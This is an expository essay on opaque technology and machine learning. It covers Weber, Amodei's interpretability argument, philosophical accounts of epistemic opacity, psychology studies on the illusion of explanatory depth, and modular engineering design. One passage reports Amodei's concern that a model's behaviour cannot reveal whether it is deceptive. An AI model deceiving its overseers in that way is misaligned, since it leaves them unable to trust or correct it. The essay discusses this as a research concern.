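# Technology that its users do not understand, and what it means for opaque machine learning

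## The claim that opaque technology is nothing new

People rely every day on machines, medicines and computer programs whose workings they cannot explain. Philosophers call such a system opaque to the person using it. Usually a designer or repairer could explain how it works. In machine learning, however, a computer sets a program's internal numbers automatically from data, and even the developers cannot fully explain how the program arrives at its results. Philosophers, engineers and AI companies disagree about whether this situation is new.

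In his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) gave the example of a streetcar passenger who, unless he is a physicist, has no idea how the car moves and doesn't need to know. He counts on the car's behaviour and plans his day by it. Weber thought the same was true of money, and bet that the economists in his audience would each give a different answer if asked how money comes to buy things. People in what he called "savage" societies knew incomparably more about their own tools. He concluded that modern life had not made individuals better informed about the conditions they live under, but had given them the "knowledge or belief" that anyone who cared to find out how a thing worked "could learn it at any time".

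So the passenger is at ease partly because the streetcar has a good record, and partly because somebody already understands it and he could learn how it works if he took the trouble. Weber's words "or belief" matter here, because hardly any passenger ever tests whether he could learn it.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argued that even the developers of modern AI systems do not understand how they work. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn of this ignorance, and are right to be, because it is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". When a video game character speaks a line, he explained, a person wrote that line into the program. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody programmed its choice of words, and nobody can say at a precise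 level why one word appeared instead of another. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, as a gardener provides water, light and a trellis, but do not design the structure that results.

Amodei's claim about the history of technology is narrower than it first sounds. In a footnote he lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes, human evolution and the development of the brain. Almost none of these are products of engineering, so they don't contradict his claim, but they show that this sort of ignorance is not new to science. He also doesn't think the ignorance about AI models is permanent, and was ready to bet that within five to ten years researchers would have reliable ways of diagnosing problems inside even very advanced models.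 He was writing to advocate more effort in interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's numbers and internal activity how it produces its outputs, and the essay mentions Anthropic's hope of a commercial advantage from that work.

The software engineer Lorin Hochstein, who has no such stake, often writes about large systems that no single person understands. Yet in *LLMs are weird, man*, a May 2025 post on Surfing Complexity, he argues that ignorance about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, is "different in kind" from ignorance of complex systems. He admits he would struggle to explain a zipper, but zippers and mobile phones feel "in principle understandable" to him. He can say exactly how a computer stores the number two, but not how Claude represents two as a concept, just as no one can say how a brain does. Engineers also had to study the transistor's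 properties after they had made it, but he considers that unlike taking apart one's own product to find out how it performs its tasks at all.

Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (February 2026) concludes that nobody ever understands the whole of something like the telephone network, and that AI will make this worse, but that it is "a situation that we've been in for a long time". This is compatible with the blog's earlier post, though the two seem to reach opposite verdicts, because the earlier post is about the inside of a single component and this one is about systems that people assemble out of many layers.

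Other writers see machine learning as less of a departure from earlier technology. An occasional programmer writing in Eurozine objected to press reports implying that software was comprehensible before machine learning, and concluded that people should not demand more of software than of the other black boxes they use. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) adds that students of nature, mind and society have long dealt with processes in which they could see the beginning and end but not the middle. For a very long time, they called one such hidden mechanism "sympathy".

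The continuity claim is that the opacity of learned systems puts users in the same position they have long been in with other technology. The discontinuity claim is that the situation is new, because not even the makers understand the system. Supporters of the first claim can cite Weber's point that the passenger does not know how the streetcar works, and supporters of the second can cite his point that the passenger could find out.

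### Who understands a car's brakes

Much of the disagreement turns on the word "understand", which covers several things that come apart in any ordinary car.

A driver knows that pressing the brake pedal slows the car, that pressing harder slows it more, that the car takes longer to stop on a wet road, and that a certain warning light means the car should go to a garage. This is functional understanding, or knowing what a system does and how to operate it. It is enough for someone to drive safely for decades without knowing why the pedal works.

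The mechanic knows that the brake pedal pushes a piston, which puts brake fluid under pressure, and that the fluid carries the pressure through pipes to the wheels, where other pistons squeeze pads against a metal disc. Mechanistic understanding is this kind of knowledge of how a system's parts interact to produce what it does. It lets the mechanic reason backwards from a fault to its cause. For example, a soft pedal suggests air in the pipes, because air compresses much more easily than brake fluid.

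The brake engineer also has mechanistic understanding, but it is more detailed and quantitative. A force F on a piston of area A₁ produces a pressure F/A₁ in the fluid, and a wheel piston of area A₂ then presses with a force F × A₂/A₁, so a wheel piston with five times the area presses five times as hard. The engineer chooses these areas, divides the braking between front and rear wheels, and calculates how much heat the discs must absorb on a long descent. For the pads, though, the engineer may just use the supplier's coefficient of friction and the temperature range over which it holds.

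The materials scientist studies how that number depends on the resins, fibres and metals in the pad, and on the thin film that forms as pad and disc rub together. The scientist has learned much of this by testing mixtures, and may have no idea how the car's electronics release and reapply the brakes in a skid.

None of these people could explain the whole system, but someone understands each part, which is called distributed understanding. Everyone in the chain relies on what others know without being able to check it, a condition called epistemic dependence. The engineer reading the supplier's figure is in this position as much as the driver is.

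Understanding can also lapse. Suppose the firm that wrote the anti-skid program has closed and its programmers have moved on. Nobody now understands the program, but a competent engineer with the device and its records could work it out again with reasonable effort. Such understanding is recoverable, which is close to what Weber had in mind, except that it takes a specialist rather than the passenger to recover it.

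How much a person ought to know about a technology depends on their job. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) illustrates this with a machine-learned system that estimates the risk of a loan. The bank teller who operates it must know what to enter under "income" and which output to pass on. The software engineer who maintains it must be able to identify and change the internal quantities that lead from the entries to the estimate. Amodei and Hochstein both grant that developers know how they built and trained a language model. But they find that people at every level of expertise lack most of the kind of knowledge a mechanic has, of which parts do what when the system produces a given result.

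### Opacity and its sources

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave one of the most influential definitions of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He was answering Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had written that computer simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". Philosophers were already arguing about whether computer methods raise new problems before today's language models existed.

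Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given moment exactly when there is some "epistemically relevant" element of it that the person does not know at that moment. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) He also defines a stronger notion, essential epistemic opacity, for processes whose relevant elements are "impossible" for a person to know in full because of the kind of being that person is.

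On this account, a technology is opaque to particular people. A streetcar may be opaque to the passenger but not to the engineer who built it. Not knowing a single relevant element is enough to make something opaque, so nearly everything would be opaque to nearly everyone unless the word "relevant" excludes a good deal. Humphreys leaves its meaning open, remarking that one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to matter. *Grounds for trust* (2019) takes the relevant elements to be the steps that justify the result, and lets someone who already knows how a half-adder (a circuit that adds two binary digits) works take its inner workings for granted. When someone is deciding whether to rely on a system, the relevant elements are most naturally the facts about how it works that bear on that decision. A driver who has never heard of the resin in the brake pads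 may then know everything relevant. *Opacity thought through* instead treats opacity as a matter of degree, so a method is more opaque the harder people find it to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Humphreys had in mind simulations whose calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group could follow them. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) gives the example of someone who stops such a program midway and looks inside, but can neither reconstruct how it reached that point nor predict what it would do next. Humphreys saw a parallel with research divided among groups of scientists, where no one person understands all of it, but he held that opacity in computing has very different sources.

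Zednik reads "impossible" here as a practical matter that depends on a person's time, money and computing power, so better tools of analysis could make fewer systems essentially opaque. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice, where a person lacks the training or time to go through a model's countless connections, from opacity in principle, where no user or developer is in a position to understand the model. They think virtually all systems trained on large datasets have both. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to always explaining opacity by a person's limits, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from them.

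In these terms, Amodei claims that language models are currently opaque to everyone. He does not call them essentially opaque, and his bet on interpretability implies that he thinks they are not. Showing that researchers could one day understand a model therefore does not refute his claim.

A learned model can be opaque even to the people who made it, because its behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer has set automatically from data, and not on rules that a person wrote. The Eurozine essayist, by contrast, wrote the rules for a filter to recognise spammers on Twitter in 2008. It checked, for instance, whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link, and whether its description contained words like "free" or "bargain". Each yes added a point, each no took one away, and an account with three points or more counted as a spammer. The essayist had chosen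 every value and could give a reason for it. A learned version might start from the same checks, but a training procedure would adjust the values by trial and error until the filter correctly sorted accounts that people had already labelled. Large language models have billions of weights, and no programmer writes the list of checks either.

The developers can read every one of the network's weights. Zednik explains that they choose the general architecture, the learning procedure and the training material, and typically let the procedure set the weights. Knowing the weights would not explain much, because they interact in complicated ways, and the patterns that matter in a large network often do not correspond to individual weights. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys later called a problem of this kind representational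 opacity. He and Alvarado asked whether some of a network's representations, which match no familiar concept in language, might be permanently unknowable.

Jenna Burrell sorted opacity by its source. Writing about spam filters, search engines, credit scoring and similar systems, Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished:

- secrecy, where a company or state deliberately keeps the workings of its system to itself;
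- lack of training, where the code may be open to inspection but only specialists can read it;
- a mismatch between human reasoning and the way learning algorithms operate at the scale that makes them useful.

The mismatch is between how a learned model reaches a result, by combining a vast number of small numerical influences, and how a person explains a decision, by giving a few meaningful reasons. Disclosure removes secrecy, and study or a hired expert makes up for lack of training. These remedies do little about the mismatch, because an expert who receives the full list of weights still has no explanation. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) summarises a parallel list by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in which proprietary secrecy is "not particularly new" but the "natural" opacity of some deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) poses new challenges for the law.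 Someone who holds the discontinuity claim can accept that secrecy and lack of training are nothing new, because in both cases somebody still understands the system.

### The continuity argument in steps

The argument from past technology often appears as a passing remark. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have always relied on technology they did not understand.
2. This was usually reasonable.
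3. What made it reasonable is also present with learned models.
4. So relying on learned models can be reasonable in the same way.

Reliance here means acting on the expectation that something will work, as the passenger does when he boards. Trust in the stronger sense requires someone others can hold responsible, and the argument as it stands includes no such person.

Historical evidence could refute premise 1, but how much is needed depends on what the premise means. If it means only that users often lacked mechanistic understanding, a critic would have to show that users of earlier technology mostly had it. Weber gives such a critic some support, since he thought that people in simpler societies knew their tools well, so the word "always" may be too strong. If the premise means that people relied on things nobody understood, a critic need only find someone who did understand in each alleged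 case. Only this stronger version contradicts Amodei directly, and evidence that users were ignorant does not establish it.

In premise 2, whether reliance was "reasonable" depends on the evidence people had at the time, not on whether it succeeded. Sailors who took lemons against scurvy, an example from Eurozine, acted reasonably if they had evidence that lemons helped, even if they did not know why. Someone who swallowed a tonic purely on the salesman's word may have acted unreasonably even if it did no harm. The premise would be false if, more often than not, people who relied on technology they did not understand lacked adequate grounds at the time. Historians would have trouble checking this, because devices and remedies that failed early tend to be forgotten, so the surviving record makes past users look wiser than they were.

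Assessing premise 3 requires knowing what made past reliance reasonable. It may have been that engineers understood the device and answered for it, that testing or long use had shown it worked, or that people could find and fix its faults. The premise fails if whatever justified reliance in earlier cases is missing with learned models. If the justification was expert understanding, Amodei's statement, if true, refutes the premise. His statement does not refute it if the justification was a record of performance, because people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes.

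Wood and Rebera propose another ground, the user's own judgment. They argue, with soldiers as their main example, that people of good character and well-developed judgment can use opaque systems responsibly if they know a sufficient minimum about what the systems do. To refute this form of premise 3, a critic would have to show that experience with learned models does not produce dependable judgment about them.

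Another defence of premise 3 compares models with human decision-makers rather than with streetcars. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that machine learning is typically opaque even to experts, but reports a suggestion by John Zerilli and colleagues that critics may be applying a double standard, since people cannot always explain their own decisions to the level that critics demand of machines. The comparison helps premise 3 only if whatever makes it reasonable to rely on a human judge or doctor also holds for a model.

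Line 4 is a conclusion, so a critic who accepts the premises has to find something in learned models that outweighs the old grounds. Wood and Rebera themselves offer one candidate. Suppose an opaque recognition system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human reviews the footage, the mistake goes no further, but if the system directs an autonomous weapon, the mistake can become an attack that nobody can stop. Amodei offers another candidate, deception. He argues that observing a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to discover whether it deceives, much as one learns little by asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. To refute line 4 outright, though, a critic would have to show that such considerations outweigh the old grounds in every case, because a single case, such as a well-tested spam filter, is enough to make "can be reasonable" true.

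## What people know about the devices they use

Premise 1 of the continuity argument is that people have always relied on technology they did not understand. For more than twenty years, psychologists have tested the weaker reading of this premise, that users often lack mechanistic understanding. They have found that many users know very little about even simple devices and most think they know more than they do.

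### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood such things as zippers, can openers and sewing machines, and then made them explain. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, and Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

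1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (deep, expert understanding), with examples of what different levels look like.
2. They rated their understanding of 48 items.
3. For four of the items they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, and then rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a diagnostic question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and gave another rating.
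5. They read a short expert explanation, rated their earlier understanding again in the light of it, and finally rated what they understood now.

Ratings fell after people tried to explain. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of d = 0.49, calculated from two of the original studies. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so ratings fell by about half a standard deviation. If the ratings are normally distributed, the average first rating would be higher than about 69% of the later ones.

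General overconfidence does not explain this, because Rozenblit and Keil found no such drop for procedures, such as how to bake a cake, and a much smaller one for facts (the names of capital cities) and stories (the plots of films). They called the result the illusion of explanatory depth. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) attributes the illusion to properties that explanatory understanding has and other knowledge lacks. One plausible difference is how quickly people find out that they don't know. Someone who tries to name the capital of Mongolia succeeds or fails within seconds, but someone who feels familiar with zippers may never have had to say what the slider does to the teeth. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports the illusion in children too, in second and fourth graders.

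Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that part of the drop came from the wording. Under the original instructions, people rated how well they understood each item. A person may fairly answer "very well" about a zipper if they think the question is about what zippers do, but the later task is about the mechanism. The researchers ran the procedure on 83 undergraduates with a zipper and a manual air pump, and told some of them from the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings. With these instructions, the illusion was considerably smaller (d = 0.60 for the difference between the instructions). It disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper.

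The researchers also expected people to explain each device better after comparing it with similar ones. Instead, the explanations stayed shallow, and the comparison made the drop larger.

So a misunderstanding between experimenter and participant probably explains some of the original effect, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point out that participants in the classic procedure read a detailed mechanistic explanation of a sample device before rating anything, which showed them what sort of understanding the experimenters meant. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides and earthquakes, which nobody operates and which have no purpose to confuse with a mechanism. The illusion appeared somewhat smaller for these phenomena, though the difference fell just short of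 statistical significance.

### Bicycles and thermostats

In 2006 Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested people's knowledge directly instead of relying on their own ratings of it. She chose the bicycle, a machine whose important parts are in plain view. She gave people an incomplete sketch of one and asked them to draw in the missing frame, pedals and chain. She then asked them to choose the correct position for each part from four pictures, in case their mistakes came from poor drawing.

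Lawson counted only errors that would seriously impair a working bicycle. Some people drew a frame that joined the front wheel to the back wheel, so the rider could not steer. Others ran the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned. Others put the pedals where they could not drive the chain.

| Group | People | At least one error in drawing | At least one error in choosing |
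|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, not told the purpose | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The non-experts were students, prospective students and their parents. About four in five of the students and prospective students cycled rarely or never, but almost all of these infrequent riders had learned to ride, and nearly half owned a bicycle. The 30 non-experts who cycled at least once a month did about as badly as the rest, so occasional riding does not seem to teach people how a bicycle works. Lawson found the experts largely through cycling groups, and 88% of them rode at least weekly.

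Telling people to think about function did not help. The group given this instruction made more errors, but Lawson attributes most of the increase to its larger share of women. Among non-experts, women made about three times as many errors as men. Lawson could not explain this gap by experience alone, since male non-experts did about as well as expert women who cycled far more.

Non-experts in the first group rated their knowledge at 4.6 out of 7 beforehand and 4.5 afterwards. This drop was much smaller than the one Rozenblit and Keil found, and it was not statistically significant. Lawson's participants did not have to write an explanation, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. People who rated themselves higher made fewer errors, but the correlation was moderate at best (between −0.29 and −0.48 across the first three groups), so a person's self-rating was a poor guide to whether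 they could place the chain correctly.

The group with a real bicycle in view did about as well as the experts. People apparently don't memorize what they can see at a glance, and for most purposes they don't need to. As Zemla and Corral note, a person can ride a bicycle, notice that the chain has come loose, or search for how to fix it without completely understanding the machine. Weber made a similar point about the streetcar when he said that anyone who wanted to know how it worked could find out, which takes only a few seconds with a bicycle.

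People have to guess how their home heating works, because the working parts are out of sight. In 1986 the anthropologist Willett Kempton described two theories that American householders held about their thermostats. The correct theory is that the thermostat senses the room's temperature and runs the furnace until the room reaches the setting. A higher setting makes an ordinary furnace run longer, but it does not produce heat any faster. The other theory is that the dial works as a valve, like a car's accelerator, and turning it further makes the heat come faster. Someone who believes this may turn the dial all the way up in a cold room, which will not warm the room any sooner and may leave it too hot.

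Kempton argued that the valve theory nevertheless helped people use their thermostats well enough. A house loses heat faster the warmer it is compared with the air outside, so a higher setting burns more fuel over a day. People who hold the valve theory expect this for the wrong reason, and correctly conclude that turning the dial down at night saves money. Because their rooms warm up and their bills change roughly as they expect, they have little reason to notice that the theory is false.

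Many of Lawson's participants could not describe the mechanism of a bicycle, while some of Kempton's householders had a definite but false theory of how their device worked. Both groups knew enough to use their devices, so successful use of a device is weak evidence that a person knows how it works.

### Mistaking one kind of knowledge for another

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that the two often do not match. People cannot directly measure how well they understand a pen, so they judge by whatever comes to mind. For a familiar device, that is usually what it does and how to use it.

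Zemla and Corral tested whether this inflates the ratings. They asked 329 undergraduates how well they understood 41 devices, including a car, a stapler and a desk fan. Half the students saw a picture of each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for those with exposed parts. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for 40 of the 41 devices, and almost the same in both conditions for the spray bottle.

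That is a big gap, but the pictures may have revealed unfamiliar parts as well as directing attention to mechanisms. A student who sees a stapler in six pieces may lower the rating simply because they never knew it had those parts. Zemla and Corral therefore ran a second experiment, with 381 students and no pictures. Before rating each device, some students judged an unrelated statement about function, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Others judged an unrelated one about a mechanism, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. A control group judged no statements.

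Ratings averaged 4.84 after statements about mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about functions and 5.11 in the control group. The result fits the idea that people think of function unless something prompts them otherwise, although Zemla and Corral warn against reading much into the lack of a difference between the function and control groups. The effect was very small, with a student's group accounting for about 0.6% of the variation in ratings, against about 11% in the picture experiment. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, so they may have lowered students' confidence in general. Neither experiment tested what the students knew about the devices, so a lower rating was not necessarily more accurate.

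In an older study, Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts. This seems to conflict with the idea that seeing a device's parts makes people more modest about their understanding. Zemla and Corral suggest that such devices also tend to have fewer parts, and so are easier to understand. Their picture experiment avoids this problem by comparing each device with itself.

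People also mistake what others know for what they know themselves. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb gave online participants short news reports of invented discoveries, such as glowing rocks. Some reports said that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others said they did not. None of the reports explained it, but participants rated their own understanding higher when the report said that scientists understood. Sloman and Rabb called this the community-of-knowledge effect. It did not appear when the report said that the scientists' knowledge was inaccessible to others, which suggests that people count knowledge as partly theirs when they think they could access it.

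Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, repeated the experiment with 291 online participants, using humming stalactites from the original studies and a new invented phenomenon, desert rocks that melt on contact with water. Participants again rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon. They also thought they could explain it better and were more likely to believe that it existed. Whether the scientists understood accounted for about 12% of the variation in participants' ratings of their understanding and about 10% of the variation in how well they thought they could explain the phenomenon. Jones and Haga had predicted a weaker effect when the report cited a local newspaper instead of an academic journal, but the source made no difference to participants' ratings of their understanding.

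In the replication, participants were also more likely to say that they had received an explanation when the scientists understood, and this difference was larger than the effect on understanding itself (about 19% of the variation). Jones and Haga take it as part of the same effect. But the words "scientists have thoroughly explained" may have led some participants to think that the description they had just read was the explanation. Misjudging the text in this way is a somewhat different mistake from borrowing the scientists' knowledge.

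In a second study, 396 people considered scientific testimony from a forensic evaluator in a mock court hearing. The effect made them rate the expert as more credible and give the testimony more weight, partly because they felt more similar to the expert. This matters in court because jurors who feel they understand the science have less reason to ask whether it is sound.

The evidence for another social explanation is weaker. Gaviria and Corredor first found that people overrate their understanding most on topics they feel they ought to know about, but they did not find this effect when they tested 255 students on events from their country's history. Making the students hold other material in memory while they rated themselves also had no direct effect on the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory task showed a larger illusion, but this result came from an exploratory analysis after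 the main predictions had failed.

### When the device is an AI system

The findings on bicycles and pens bear on AI only indirectly, but several conditions that inflate people's ratings of their own understanding also hold for someone using a chatbot. The user sees no internal parts and soon learns what the system does and how to operate it. Information is always within reach, and earlier studies that Zemla and Corral review found that people think they understand things better when they have access to the internet. The chatbot also explains things. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a topic to them, partly because they assume that knowing what happens means understanding why. That paper concerns online videos, but a fluent answer from a language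 model could plausibly have the same effect.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that when a model predicts well, it gives people the impression that somebody understands the causes. They say ChatGPT often predicts well but almost nobody finds it easy to understand. Their oldest example is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable, but gave a verbal explanation that would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. They base their argument on cases and did not run an experiment on AI users.

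Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argued in 2022 that people are under the illusion that they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, partly because they project their own way of deciding onto other people. This would help explain the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues suspect. So we also cannot assume that people overestimate their understanding of an AI system as much as they overestimate their understanding of a zipper.

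The community-of-knowledge effect predicts that users who assume an AI company's engineers understand their model will feel that they understand it somewhat better themselves. If they then learn that the engineers cannot explain its outputs, that feeling should weaken, just as people in Sloman and Rabb's work felt they understood a discovery less when the scientists who made it could not explain it. Amodei's remark that outsiders are often alarmed by this news is consistent with the prediction, but testing it would require an experiment that tells different users different things about the engineers and compares the users' ratings of their own understanding.

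### Ignorance among users and among makers

The experiments give good support to the weaker reading of premise 1, at least for people alive today. Users commonly don't understand how devices they have handled for years work, and they seldom notice this until someone asks them to explain. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers in modern societies, so the experiments cannot settle whether Weber was right about simpler societies, and people from past societies can no longer be tested.

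Misunderstanding a bicycle or a thermostat usually does little harm, but people can be just as overconfident about things that are dangerous to get wrong. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely themselves, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". Lawson, an experienced diver, recounts how she once slipped into a harbour carrying three people's lead weight belts, although she knew that her own belt was adjusted to leave her only just buoyant. She sank and nearly drowned before she let go of the spare belts.

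These studies do not support the stronger reading of premise 1, that people have relied on things nobody understood, because the participants were users, not makers. Lawson's cycling experts mostly put the chain in the right place, and the bicycles' designers certainly could. Expertise does not remove the illusion, however. Gaviria and Corredor report research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics. This is evidence that experts think they know more than they do, though they may still know far more than anyone else. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that the gaps in lay understanding are severe and that scientists may not be so different, but that science succeeds because scientists learn to use what other people understand.

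## How engineers divide a system that no one understands whole

Engineers also depend on what other people understand. Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, noticed this at a conference on technological literacy, where a sociologist reported that fewer than 20% of people knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether he did. In a passage of *Designing Engineers* (1994) that Surfing Complexity reproduces, he considered what the question meant and asked, "Does anyone know how their telephone works?" He knew how to dial, and he could picture the physics of the handset, where the speaker's voice vibrates a diaphragm and drives a coil back and forth in a magnetic field. But a call also depends on routing rules, echo-suppression algorithms, satellites, rival companies sharing one network, repair crews, investment and regulation.

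His answer was that "no single individual alone" knows how all the parts of a telephone system work together (quoted in Newberry, 2007, *Engineers and Technological Literacy*). Whether someone knows how a telephone works therefore depends on which layer the question is about. Newberry, an engineer, can explain in theory how most of a car's systems work, but has to trust a mechanic when his car breaks down.

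The telephone supports the stronger reading of premise 1, that people have relied on things nobody understood, but only for the system as a whole, because each item on Bucciarelli's list was somebody's job. It isn't obvious why this distributed understanding should ever be enough. If any part of a system can interfere with any other, people who understand each part separately still know little about what the parts will do together.

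### Counting the interactions

Suppose a machine has 100 parts and each may affect any other. An engineer who wants to understand the machine then has 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs of parts to consider.

Now suppose the designers divide the system into ten modules of ten parts, and allow parts in different modules to affect each other only through an agreed connection between the modules. Each module has 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs of parts inside it, which makes 450 for all ten. There are also 45 pairs of modules, for a total of 495. An engineer responsible for one module has to think about only the 45 pairs inside it and its connections to the nine other modules, which makes 54 relationships.

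The engineer can ignore the 4,500 pairs of parts that lie in different modules only if the 45 connections between modules capture everything that passes between them. Drawing boundaries on a diagram does not ensure this. Counting pairs also leaves out effects that require three or more parts at once.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes the kind of system in which such a division works. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on their aggregate behaviour but not on their internal details.

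His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For the same temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, slowly between cubicles on either side of a room wall, and not directly between cubicles that share no wall. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, but the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

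Simon also explained why complex things so often have this structure, with a parable about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. Both make watches of 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, combines those in tens, and then combines ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the assembly he is working on. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Adding n parts in a row without interruption then takes (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 attempts on average, which is about 2.3 million for Tempus. Hora must complete 111 assemblies at about 10.6 attempts each, or roughly 1,170 attempts in total. Tempus therefore does about 2,000 times as much work, though Simon estimated 4,000 with a rougher calculation.

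Being able to check parts separately also shortens a search. In another of Simon's examples, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar would have to try about fifty billion billion combinations on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about 500 tries. An engineer who can test each module separately has a similar advantage over one who can only test the whole machine.

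Simon warned that we may be largely unable to understand any important systems that are complex but not hierarchical, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we can manage. This is relevant to learned models, whose weights do not come divided into modules with stated connections. It may also be relevant to ordinary software, since Konrad Hinsen argues on his blog that the architecture Simon described is uncommon there and that today's development tools do not seem to support it.

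### Hiding decisions behind an interface

Simon was mainly describing systems that already exist, but programmers have to decide where to put the boundaries. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an index from lines of text. The program makes every rotation of each line, so that "red brick house" also yields "brick house red" and "house red brick", then sorts the results alphabetically.

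The conventional design gave each step its own module, one to read the lines, one to rotate them, one to sort them and one to print them. But all these modules read the stored text directly from memory, so their programmers had to know exactly how it was laid out. If someone later stopped packing four characters into each unit of memory, all four modules would have to change.

In Parnas's alternative, only a line-storage module handles the memory layout. Another module might request the third character of the second word of line seven, and the storage module returns it. Its programmer can rearrange the memory without telling anyone, as long as such requests still return the right characters. Parnas called this information hiding. Each module hides a design decision that is likely to change, and its interface (the stated behaviour that others may rely on) reveals as little as possible about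 how the module works.

Parnas judged that a programmer could understand his modules one at a time, whereas the conventional program would make sense only as a whole. He admitted that this judgement was subjective, and he did not test it on other programmers. He noted that both designs could produce identical running programs, because the boundaries between modules exist for the people who write, change and try to understand the code. He also found a mistake in his own design. He had specified the order of the rotated lines, although the other modules did not need to know it, and this ruled out some simpler ways of writing the program.

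An interface works like a promise from the people who make a component to the people who use it. A reader of Surfing Complexity commented that an engineer only needs to know how the other parts "promise" to work, and reports any part that doesn't work as promised to the people who know it. According to Newberry, engineers in general prefer components that are simple on the outside, however complicated they are inside, and treat the inside as someone else's problem.

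People have to negotiate these promises. Penguin's description of *Designing Engineers* presents design as a constant negotiation among engineers, scientists, accountants, marketing people and customers, in which agreeing on definitions is as much a part of the work as making things.

### What happens when someone types a web address

Surfing Complexity discusses a common question in programming interviews: what happens when you type a web address into a browser and press Enter? A complete answer covers every layer from the keyboard to the transistors. The table lists the main layers, who understands each one, and what the makers of the other layers can take for granted.

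| Layer | Who understands it | What others can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and operating system | Operating-system programmers | The browser receives each character once, in the order typed |
| Domain name system (DNS), which looks up the site's numerical address | DNS operators | A site's name leads to a current address for it |
| HTTP, the format for requests and replies | Browser and web-server programmers | The server can read the request, and the browser can read the reply |
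| TLS, which encrypts the exchange | Cryptographers and security engineers | Nobody along the way can read the exchange or alter it unnoticed |
| TCP, which manages delivery | Network programmers | Data that arrive are complete and in order |
| IP, which carries small packets of data between networks | Network engineers | Packets usually reach the right address, but some may be lost or out of order |
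| Wi-Fi, which carries packets by radio | Radio engineers | Packets usually get from the laptop to the router |
| Processor | Chip designers | Each instruction has the effect that the manual describes |

TCP provides reliable delivery even though IP, the layer beneath it, is unreliable, as the programmer Joel Spolsky explained in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002). TCP numbers the data so that the receiving computer can put it in order and acknowledge what has arrived, and the sending computer repeats anything that goes unacknowledged. The browser's programmers can therefore write as if data never went missing. They also don't need to know whether the user has Wi-Fi or a cable, though the two use quite different physics.

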